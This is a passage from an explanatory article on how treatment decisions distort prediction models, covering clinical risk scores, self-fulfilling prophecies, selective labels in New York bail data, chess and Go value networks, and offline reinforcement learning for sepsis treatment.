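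Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) had made the same comparison in *Prediction meets causal inference* for 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, with a kidney transplant as the treatment. Their example was a 50-year-old followed for ten years.

| What the model estimates | COVID-19 patient (intensive care) | Dialysis patient (transplant) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, with treatment given as in the data | 40% | 43% |
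| Risk of death or of receiving the treatment | 46% | 95% |
| Risk of death before receiving the treatment | 33% | 34% |
| Risk of death if nobody received the treatment | 39% | 59–62% |

The last row is the one to use when deciding whether a patient can go without the treatment. For the COVID-19 patient it is clearly wrong, because removing intensive care should raise the risk above 40%, not lower it to 39%. Prosepe and colleagues mainly blame unmeasured confounders. Their data lacked breathing rate and blood oxygen, which help show how ill a patient is. If doctors sent the sickest patients to intensive care, the model would have underestimated the benefit of that care, much as PREDICT makes blood-pressure drugs look harmful. The error was easy to notice only because it put the two risks in the wrong order. An estimate of 45% would have looked reasonable even if the true risk was 60%.

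The dialysis estimate of 59–62% is above 43%, as it should be, but that doesn't show that it is accurate. The adjustment used age, type of dialysis, other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If doctors used other signs of health to choose healthier patients for transplants, those left on dialysis were sicker than the adjustment reflected, and the estimate is too high.

Counting treatment as a bad outcome is similar to the fix Cooper and colleagues tried for pneumonia. In the COVID-19 data, this approach moved patients under 70 up the ranking, because they often went to intensive care but seldom died. A hospital that used this ranking to allocate scarce beds would tend to repeat doctors' earlier preferences about which patients to treat.

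Prosepe and colleagues also reviewed 33 published COVID-19 models. Developers recommended using 21 of them to decide on treatment, although their method of analysis did not suit that purpose. Twelve of those 21 papers did not mention treatments given after the prediction.

### When a harmful prediction comes true

Using a score changes who gets treated, which changes the outcomes that people later use to check the score. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues give an example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for patients predicted to survive longer, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better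 to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

An invented example shows why the usual accuracy check would miss this. Suppose the centre used to treat everyone, and 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survived six months, as did 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours. The model then predicts 70% and 40%. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months.

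| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: survivors per 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours: survivors per 100 | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Although twenty more people have died, the model appears to have improved. Its AUC, with ties counting as half, goes up because the two groups are now further apart.

A useful model can seem to get worse once a clinic acts on its scores. Suppose that when the clinic treats nobody, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The clinic then starts treating the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups now have more similar heart attack rates. A team that monitored only AUC might withdraw the model.

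Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results on AUC for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, reports that researchers have observed self-fulfilling prophecies in decisions about resuscitation.

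Another common check is *calibration*, which means that among patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes it predicts. In the invented centre, the model still predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The prediction would have stayed correct only if the centre had kept treating them or radiotherapy had made no difference to their survival.

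They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, because the centre wanted to spare patients side effects, and it could do so by stopping an ineffective treatment without changing survival. But stable calibration cannot be evidence that a model has saved lives.

### Predictions under interventions

Developers can correct this by estimating a separate risk for each treatment option, which statisticians call *prediction under interventions*. They first specify the decision, including who faces it and when. The data should contain patients who could have received any of the options, and each patient's record should start when the decision is made. Measuring the predictors before treatment begins avoids the mistake in the smoking example.

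Next they define the risk under each option precisely. The untreated risk is the risk if the patient doesn't take a statin at any time in the next ten years. "Not taking a statin today" would allow the patient to start one next year, which was the problem with QRISK3.

Developers then adjust for the confounders, for example by including them in the model as predictors. A doctor may not know some of them at the time of prediction, however, such as blood tests that a patient will have next year. In that case, developers can use *inverse-probability weighting*, which gives each patient the weight

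w = 1 / P(A = a | X)

Here a is the treatment option the patient received, and X is the patient's recorded confounders. Patients who received an option that was unusual for people like them get more weight, because they also represent similar patients who received the other option.

For example, suppose there are 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and doctors leave 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones untreated. The untreated risk of death is 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones, so 8 people die in each untreated group. The raw death rate among the untreated is 16 in 100, or 16%. With weighting, each untreated mild case counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each untreated severe case 1/0.2 = 5 times:

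(8 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) / (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 50 / 200 = 25%

This is the death rate to expect if all 200 patients went untreated.

If patients can start treatment later, the analyst stops following each patient who starts. Those who remain untreated get a weight of one divided by their probability of having stayed untreated so far. If 10% of similar untreated patients start at each of three visits, a patient still untreated after the third gets a weight of 1 / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.37.

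Weighting is not enough if the analyst then pools treated and untreated patients and leaves treatment out of the model. When Groenwold and colleagues did this in their simulated trials, they got the same results as when they ignored treatment.

After choosing the weights, developers check whether enough patients of each kind went untreated. If doctors had left only one of the 100 severe cases untreated, that patient would have a weight of 100, and half of the estimate would depend on whether that patient lived. If doctors had treated all the severe cases, no weight could recover their untreated risk. Developers would then have to predict over a shorter period, in which some similar patients were still untreated, or leave severe cases out of the model's scope.

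In the last step, validation, developers compare predictions of untreated risk with the weighted outcomes of people who stayed untreated, not with everyone's recorded outcomes. This test has the same weaknesses as the method itself. If doctors had reasons for treating that nobody recorded, the weights are wrong both when developers fit the model and when they check it. As van Geloven and colleagues (2020) point out, only the people who made the treatment decisions can say what they based them on.

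### A British application to heart disease

In another form of adjustment, Sperrin and colleagues took the effect of blood-pressure drugs from published research and fixed it in the model, instead of estimating it from the British records. Jane's predicted risk then became lower on the drugs (12.79%) than off them (17.25%).

But the model gave wrong predictions when Jane came back. Suppose that after three months on the drugs, her blood pressure has fallen from 140 to 120. Entering the new reading gives a risk of 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without, although only her blood pressure has changed. This counts part of the drugs' benefit twice, once through the treatment itself and once through the lower reading. Sperrin and colleagues corrected this by always using the last blood pressure from before treatment, which gave 13.01% and 17.54% at both visits.

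This fix becomes unwieldy with many treatments, so they also built a model that starts from a patient's ordinary predicted risk and adjusts it for changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. It estimated Jane's risk at 16.88% if she changed nothing, 12.64% with statins and 6.22% if she brought all three to healthy levels. The model assumes that a given drop in blood pressure has the same benefit whether it comes from a drug or diet.

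These numbers were hard to check. The main validation assumed that the imported treatment effects were correct. When Sperrin and colleagues tried weighting instead, the last model appeared miscalibrated, but the test was unreliable. A few patients had enormous weights, so the effective sample was a small fraction of the original one. The estimated treatment effects were also in the wrong direction, which suggests that unrecorded reasons for treatment still distorted them. Even records on 4 million people did not include enough comparable patients who had stayed on, or off, the treatments for long enough.

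### What randomised trials add

A trial that assigns treatment at random deals with both problems at the start, because each type of patient has a chance of each option and no hidden reason affects who gets which. According to van Geloven and colleagues (2025), ordinary prediction methods may give the risk under each option only in trials. But trials are often small and have strict entry criteria, so they may not cover the patients a doctor needs to assess. If people stop taking their assigned drug, researchers again need methods such as weighting to estimate the risk of staying on it. Some researchers combine trials with ordinary records to reach a wider population.

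A treatment trial does not show whether giving doctors a risk score helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing this with a *cluster-randomised trial*, which randomly gives some doctors or other caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers lack it. In the invented cancer centre, such a trial would reveal the extra deaths that the AUC did not reflect.

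Researchers who have to judge a deployed model from ordinary records also need to know whether anyone used it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes whether the recommendation entered the decision, how the clinician responded, and whether the patient got the intended treatment. Doctors may rarely look at a score their hospital has installed, or may override it for patients they know to be exceptions. In either case, comparing outcomes before and after installation would not show what happens when doctors follow the score.

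## Risks experts take for reasons the data omit, in bail and chess

Experts' unrecorded reasons, which made blood-pressure drugs look harmful in PREDICT, can mislead models outside medicine too. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gives an example in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). In the early 1980s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie and colleagues fed an experimental program hundreds of thousands of positions from grandmasters' games, hoping it would learn what leads to a win. At first the program seemed to evaluate positions better than conventional chess programs. But when it played a game, it brought out its pieces, started an attack, gave up its queen for almost nothing and soon lost.

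Kasparov's explanation is that grandmasters usually win after sacrificing the queen, their most powerful piece, because they do it only when they have calculated that it works. Michie does not seem to have described the episode in a technical report, so it should count as an anecdote. It is still plausible, because a later chess program made a milder version of the same mistake, and its designer published the details.

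### A queen in the centre of the board

Sebastian Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995) describes NeuroChess, a program that learned to evaluate positions from the results of games. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. For each earlier position, the training target was 0.98 times the program's own estimate of the position after each side had made one more move. A feature that often came before wins therefore got a high value, whether or not it helped cause the wins.

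Thrun prints a game by a version of NeuroChess that took about 90% of its training positions from expert play. The program moved its queen to the centre of the board on move three and had to rescue it from attack on move four. Grandmasters usually move the queen to the centre only when it will be safe there, so a central queen is correlated with winning in their games. From this correlation, NeuroChess had wrongly learned that the centre is a good place for a queen.

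It won that game anyway, but only about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess, a freely available program. Thrun says its terrible openings often caused the draws and losses. The queen was only part of the problem, because game results also take a long time to influence the values of opening positions.

The queen error disappeared when NeuroChess learned more from games against itself. In those games nobody checked that the centre was safe, so the program could learn what happens when it isn't. But self-play made training much slower, because the program had to search for each move instead of reading it from a database. *NeuroChess*, a web page based partly on a draft chapter of Thrun's thesis, reports that self-play alone failed and that a mixture of grandmaster games and self-play worked best. The program followed a grandmaster game for a random number of moves and then played both sides to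 the end.

This remedy works because the rules of chess determine what follows from any move, and the facts that make a queen safe are all on the board. A program that searches far enough can therefore redo the grandmaster's calculation. NeuroChess could not do this reliably because it looked only a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by 175 hand-designed features.

### AlphaGo had a different problem

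AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also had trouble learning to evaluate positions from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver and colleagues (2016) trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When they trained it on human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

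Silver and colleagues attributed the fault to correlations between positions. Successive positions in a game of Go differ by only one stone but share the same eventual winner, so the network could memorise who won each game instead of learning what makes a position good. Testing on held-out games reveals this fault but would not reveal the queen error.

They then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game AlphaGo had played against itself. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising much.

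The way Silver and colleagues generated these games could also correct an error like NeuroChess's. A network that imitated human players chose the early moves, the program then made one legal move at random, and a stronger network played both sides from there. The value network trained on the position just after the random move. Since no expert had chosen that move for a reason, the rest of the game gave evidence of its value. However, they were trying to solve the correlation problem, and their error figures don't show whether the network trained on human games had also learned to overrate unsafe moves.

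### Why bail records mislead

Courts cannot rerun a case with a randomly chosen decision. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return or may set bail, money the defendant loses by failing to appear. A model that predicts who will fail to appear could help the judge, and courts have millions of past cases to train it on.

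*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) names the main difficulty with these records. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and in bail cases it exists only if the judge released the defendant. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because judges may have chosen them using facts the file omits.

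Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, each showing two missed court dates. Fifty have a relative in the courtroom who promises to drive them to the trial. If released, 10% of those fifty would fail to appear, compared with 50% of the others. The judge can see the relatives and releases mostly the defendants who have one there.

| | Released | Failed to appear | Jailed | Would have failed to appear |
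|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in court | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| No relative in court | 10 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 9 (18%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

A model fitted to the released defendants predicts a risk of 18% for everyone with this file. If a court then released everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it would release all 100, and 30 would fail to appear instead of the predicted 18.

Some defendants stay in jail for reasons other than hidden knowledge. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge may set bail that the defendant then does or doesn't pay. Defendants who stay in jail because they can't afford bail may be no more likely to miss a court date than similar defendants who paid. If most jailed defendants were in that position, the 18% estimate could be about right, but we can't tell from the outcomes of released defendants.

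Weighting can correct some medical scores, but it cannot help with types of defendant whom every judge jails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail for this reason, even if the file contains everything the judges knew. The paper suggests using the experts' agreement as evidence to add the missing data. But if a designer fills in the missing outcomes by assuming the judges were right, the model cannot correct for any excess caution they all shared.

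### Strict and lenient judges in New York

But judges often disagree, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used these disagreements to recover some of the missing information in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They obtained records of about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. Under the law there, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, not the risk of new crimes.

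Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on each defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. Whatever the judges had seen in these defendants was therefore not enough to make them safe to release.

This does not yet show that a model could make better decisions. If a court jails these defendants and releases others in their place, its results depend on how those others behave, and many of them have no recorded outcome. The *contraction method* avoids this problem by starting with lenient judges and only ever moving people from release to jail:

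1. Rank the judges by the share of defendants they release. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Which judge a defendant faced then depended mainly on the court's schedule, so strict and lenient judges should have seen similar people.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, and use a model trained on other cases to predict each one's risk.
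3. Starting with the highest predicted risk, move defendants from the released group to jail on paper, until the share in jail matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Count the failures to appear among the people still released, and compare the number per 100 cases with the stricter judges' number.

For example, suppose a lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, 18 of whom fail to appear. A strict judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70, 12 of whom fail to appear. The model picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, and 9 of those 20 failed to appear. If those 20 had been jailed, the lenient judge would also have released 70 defendants, and 9 would have failed to appear, compared with 12 for the strict judge. This calculation uses only the recorded outcomes of released defendants, so it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants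 would have done.

In New York, the stricter judges jailed some extra defendants who were less risky than others they released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the strictest judges had chosen the extra people to jail by predicted risk, they could have jailed about half as many extra people for the same reduction in failures to appear.

The best-known estimates from Kleinberg and colleagues are larger but less secure. If the model made all the decisions, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Crime here means failure to appear, though they also found reductions in other categories, including violent crime. These estimates come from a different simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants afresh and so releases some whom judges had jailed. To predict how those people would behave, they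 used the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. In the example with the relatives, that would mean assigning an 18% risk to people whose real risk was 42%.

### How far the lenient judges' records reach

Contraction depends on lenient and strict judges getting similar cases. If lenient judges got easier ones, the comparison would make the model look better than it is. Researchers can check for differences recorded in the case files, but not for those the files omit.

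The method also tests the model only in combination with a lenient judge. In the example, the lenient judge jailed 10 people before the model was applied, perhaps because of something the judge noticed in court. Contraction leaves all 10 in jail, so the 9 failures to appear result from the judge's and the model's decisions together. A model working alone might release some of those 10. If lenient judges are also better than others at reading people, adding the model to another judge's decisions would work less well.

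A judge may also have goals that the comparison leaves out. For example, a judge might release a single parent despite a high risk that the parent will miss a court date, because jail would harm the children. If the comparison counts only missed court dates, this release would look like a mistake.

How much the records can show depends on the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest unknown outcomes. Suppose a court wants to know how many of the 100 defendants would fail to appear if it released everyone. In the strict judge's records, 12 defendants failed to appear and 30 outcomes are unknown, so the answer could be anything from 12 to 42. In the lenient judge's records, 18 failed to appear and 10 outcomes are unknown, which narrows the range to between 18 and 28. Because the two judges saw similar defendants, the narrower range applies to the strict judge's cases too.

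Comparing experts who differ in caution can therefore provide information that one careful expert's records lack. The strict judge could hear a million more cases and still leave 30% of the outcomes unknown. But even both judges' records together can't narrow the range below 10 points, and if the lenient judge has heard only a few cases, chance makes that range unreliable too.

Some economists extrapolate further, to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the example, failures to appear rise from 12 to 18 as the number released rises from 70 to 90, and a straight line through those points reaches 21 at 100. But if even lenient judges jail the riskiest people, failures should rise faster near 100, and 21 would be too low. The estimate therefore depends on how quickly failures rise between 90 and 100 releases, where there are no data.

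### Whether the judges' hidden reasons were any good

Judges' unrecorded reasons may be much less reliable than grandmasters'. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicted, from the file alone, whether a judge would release a defendant. When they used its predictions as decisions, the results were better than the judges' own. This suggests that much of what the judges responded to beyond the file, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood, was noise. Some of it may still have been useful, since an average over many cases can hide a few in which the judge knew something important.

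Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) note in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that predicting defendants' misconduct is extremely hard, even for experienced judges. In a separate journal paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

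Rambachan's test is designed to detect decisions that no private knowledge could justify. Suppose half of the defendants with long criminal records whom a judge released missed court, and other judges' cases suggest that at most 40% of the defendants with short records whom the same judge jailed would have. The judge could then have reduced missed court dates by jailing some of the first group and releasing an equal number of the second, whatever he or she knew about individuals. This assumes the judge considers a missed court date equally bad in both groups. The estimate is a minimum because the test can miss some mistakes.

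When there are too few lenient judges, researchers can ask how strong the hidden knowledge would have to be to change their conclusions. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) does this for bail by adding an imaginary unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and whether the defendant appears in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) addresses the same problem with a framework that covers common measures of model performance, such as the false positive rate.

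In the example with the relatives, an analyst might assume that jailed defendants were at least as risky as released ones with the same file, but no more than twice as risky. Their risk would then be between 18% and 36%, and the average for all 100 defendants between 18% and 27%. The true average is 30%, because the jailed defendants were 2.3 times as risky, which the analyst could not have learned from the records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions. It cites earlier work on legal appeals in which different methods produced models that behaved very differently.

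### Randomising who sees the score

A court can get better evidence by choosing at random which cases come with a risk score. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for such data. The method can compare judges' decisions with and without the score, even though no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

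Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants in each group, and 100 of those released fail to appear in the group without the score, compared with 80 in the group with it. Random assignment means that each group contains about the same number of people who would fail to appear if released, so judges with the score must have jailed about 20 more of them. Since they jailed the same total, they must also have jailed about 20 fewer people who would have come to court. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many of the 300 jailed defendants in either group would have failed to appear.

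Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Giving the judge a risk score and recommendation did not make bail decisions more accurate, and they estimated that relying on the score alone would have made the decisions worse. This is a reason to doubt that a risk score will improve on judges' decisions in every court that uses one. It doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues' results, because the Wisconsin tool was a much simpler points-based score and the court was different.

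Recommendations can also influence judges for reasons that have little to do with information. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this happened because judges who followed a recommendation would get less of the blame if the defendant committed a violent crime. Such recommendations could also produce some of the missing data, because a court that releases more borderline defendants learns how people it would previously have jailed behave.

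## Sepsis algorithms that advised less treatment for the sickest

A judge makes one bail decision about each defendant, but doctors in intensive care change a patient's treatment many times before they know whether it worked. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it evaluates each action by everything that follows from it. Many researchers have applied it to sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Sepsis records contain thousands of deaths, unlike the cliff driver's log, but they lack variety in treatment. Doctors seldom leave very sick patients untreated, so the records hardly show what happens when they do.

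Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe a typical set-up. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 47 features such as vital signs and blood tests, and divided each stay into 4-hour blocks. In each block, a policy chooses a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each dose is either zero or in one of four bands that each contain a quarter of the doses doctors gave, so there are 25 possible treatments. The reward is zero until the last block, when it is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died.

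A simple algorithm sorts patients' measurements into, say, 750 clusters and uses each cluster as a state. For every state and treatment, it estimates Q(s, a), the total expected reward from giving treatment a in state s now and the best available treatments afterwards. The learned policy is to give the treatment with the highest estimate in each state.

Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from these records tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. Doctors usually treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm had no data on equally sick patients who went untreated, so it rated minimal treatment, which doctors rarely or never tried, above treatments with known poor results.

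### How an untried treatment gets the best score

As a hypothetical example, suppose the records contain 400 patients in the sickest state, each with one decision left before the outcome. The estimated value is the average reward.

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High doses | 380 | 228 | −20 | −20 |
| Low doses | 19 | 12 | −26 | −30 |
| No treatment | 1 | 0 | +100 | −60 |

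Without treatment, 80% of these patients would die, but the only one who went untreated happened to survive, so the algorithm recommends no treatment. Such luck is not rare in a table of 18,750 estimates (750 states times 25 treatments), many based on very few patients. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate in each state tends to favor treatments whose estimates are high by luck.

Even if all of these patients had been treated, the result could have been the same. An algorithm that starts with all its estimates at zero would never update its estimate for no treatment, which would stay higher than the −20 for treatment. A neural network would instead extrapolate, perhaps from patients with milder illness who did well without treatment.

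The error also spreads to earlier decisions. The algorithm values a state by the treatment with the highest estimated value, so it now gives the sickest state +100, the same as certain survival. A treatment that lets a moderately ill patient deteriorate into that state appears to do no harm.

Data on more untreated patients would fix this coverage failure but not confounding. If doctors left patients untreated only after noticing unrecorded signs of recovery, a hundred such patients would give a stable estimate, but it would still be far too high for the other 300.

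Gottesman and colleagues also saw a policy err towards too much treatment. It controlled only the use of breathing tubes, and it used them noticeably more often than doctors did. It could identify patients who needed more care, but a tube was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

### Why the evaluation missed it

Researchers could not try these policies on patients, so they relied on off-policy evaluation. The usual method applies the weighting used for the cliff edge to whole patient histories:

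V̂ = (1/N) × Σₙ wₙRₙ

wₙ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_E(aₜ | sₜ)

Here N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the reward for patient n, π is the new policy and π_E is the doctors' policy. The weight is the product of one ratio for each block of the stay. If the new policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, the ratio is zero whenever the doctor gave a different one, so a single disagreement gives the patient's whole history zero weight.

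Few patient histories match the policy in every block. If doctors give the policy's preferred treatment 70% of the time, the chance of a match in 13 consecutive blocks is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. Each history that does match counts about 100 times. In a test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 blocks, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 blocks for patients in general. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 histories.

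The matching patients can also be unusually healthy. In one version of this estimate, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. The estimate included only patients whose doctors had given them neither, and those patients were at low risk. As in the example of mild and severe cases, no weighting can correct for this if doctors treated all the very sick patients.

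Another method builds a simulator from the records and runs the new policy in it. This uses more of the data, but the simulator shares the algorithm's ignorance of rare treatments. Gottesman and colleagues exposed the problem with a short calculation. They discounted rewards by 5% per block, so a policy with death rate m and an average stay of 13 blocks has a value of roughly

0.95¹³ × [100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m]

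The doctors' death rate was 21%, which gives a value of about 30. If nobody died, the value would be about 51, so the simulator's estimate of 50 for the learned policy would mean that almost every patient survived. An estimate of 70 would mean that patients also recovered in about half the time.

Some researchers checked the policy more directly by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the one the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which seemed to favour the learned policy. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get bigger doses, and most of the policy's dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the patients with a big gap were mostly those who were very sick.

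The treatments a policy recommends also depend on how researchers define a patient's state. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 clusters from a different random starting point, the new policy agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. When two policies disagree this often, at most one can be the best treatment plan.

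### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known of these systems is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They trained it on MIMIC records and tested it on a much larger set of records from other hospitals. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and low doses of vasopressor for more patients. They estimated, using importance weighting, that its policy had a higher value than the doctors'. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

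In a 2019 critique, Russell Jeter and colleagues suggested that the method could recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients, according to *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024). The common treatments for those patients have consistently poor results, while rare ones can have high but noisy estimated values. Jeter's team also found that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy, and they objected to giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

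In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model and tested it on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They also pointed out that the AI Clinician could choose only among treatments that doctors gave relatively often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended.

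This restriction prevents the error in the table of 400 patients, because the algorithm can no longer choose a treatment that only one of them received. The AI Clinician also tended to recommend vasopressors, which suggests that it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, it recommended a treatment that at most 5% of patients had received, which could be very few people in a small state.

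The restriction also doesn't ensure that the records contain the whole recommended course of treatment. If doctors gave each recommended dose 30% of the time, each decision would have plenty of data, but the chance of 13 matches in a row would be less than one in six million. The records would then contain almost no direct evidence about patients whose treatment followed the policy from start to finish. The restriction doesn't address confounding either.

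Like Gottesman and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues explained the no-drug policy's result by saying that the estimate includes only the healthiest patients. They denied that this affected the AI Clinician, because its recommendations were very different from giving no drugs. That shows its estimate wasn't based on the same healthy patients, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations could still have been healthier than average in some other way.

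They also reported that their simulator predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, when the true figure was 22.5%. But this tests the simulator only on the doctors' own policy, so, like the held-out driving data, it cannot reveal errors about treatments that doctors avoided.

Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to treat patients. Both sides therefore agreed that it should not yet guide care, and disagreed mainly about how much they could conclude from the old records.

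### How much the records leave open

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures the coverage problem in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from MIMIC records as a shared test for treatment policies. The simulator has 713 states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations, and doctors had used only 2,238 of these more than 20 times. Its designers had to invent the outcomes of the other 15,587. By default, they assumed that a rare treatment works like the average of the common treatments in the same state.

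Alif and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by calculating each policy's survival rate twice, first as if every rare treatment killed the patient and then as if every rare treatment cured the patient. If the figures for the common treatments are right, the true survival rate must lie between these two results.

| Policy | Rare treatments kill | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments cure |
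|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Treatment chosen at random | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default assumption, choosing treatments at random does about as well as the doctors. This result comes from the invented figures, because a random policy nearly always gives a rare treatment at some point. The doctors' range is wide because they also gave at least one rare treatment in about 48% of simulated stays. A real hospital has a record of its doctors' survival rate, so the uncertainty about the doctors comes from the simulator, but the uncertainty about a new policy that uses rare treatments would remain in a real hospital.

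One policy is certain to be better than another only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Alif and colleagues could settle 6.6% of the comparisons this way when at least one policy used rare treatments. The share rose to 46.3% when they assumed that rare treatments were no better than the common ones. But one reason to build such a system is to discover good treatments that doctors underuse, and this assumption would rule that out.

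In tests on a simulator whose true rules were known, none of the method's 152,237 verdicts was wrong. When the effects of common treatments were instead estimated from simulated records, about one verdict in ten was wrong. The ranges therefore account for treatments missing from the records, but not for errors in the estimated effects of recorded treatments.

Newer studies often use conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose steroid doses. The resulting policy gave steroids less often than doctors did and scored 1.94, compared with 1.84 for the doctors. But the study excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so it provides little evidence about what happens to people who never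 get them.

The scores are also hard to believe. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average should be about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding improvement with up to 0.15 a day for seven days, but even if every patient had received the maximum, the average would be only about 1.28. Unless they rescaled the rewards or averaged them in a way that favoured survivors, their method overestimated even the doctors' results, and by much more than the 0.10 difference between the two policies.

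### Learning which treatments to avoid

The records contain many deaths, from which an algorithm could learn what to avoid. This may need less data than finding the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for *dead-ends*, which are states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows.

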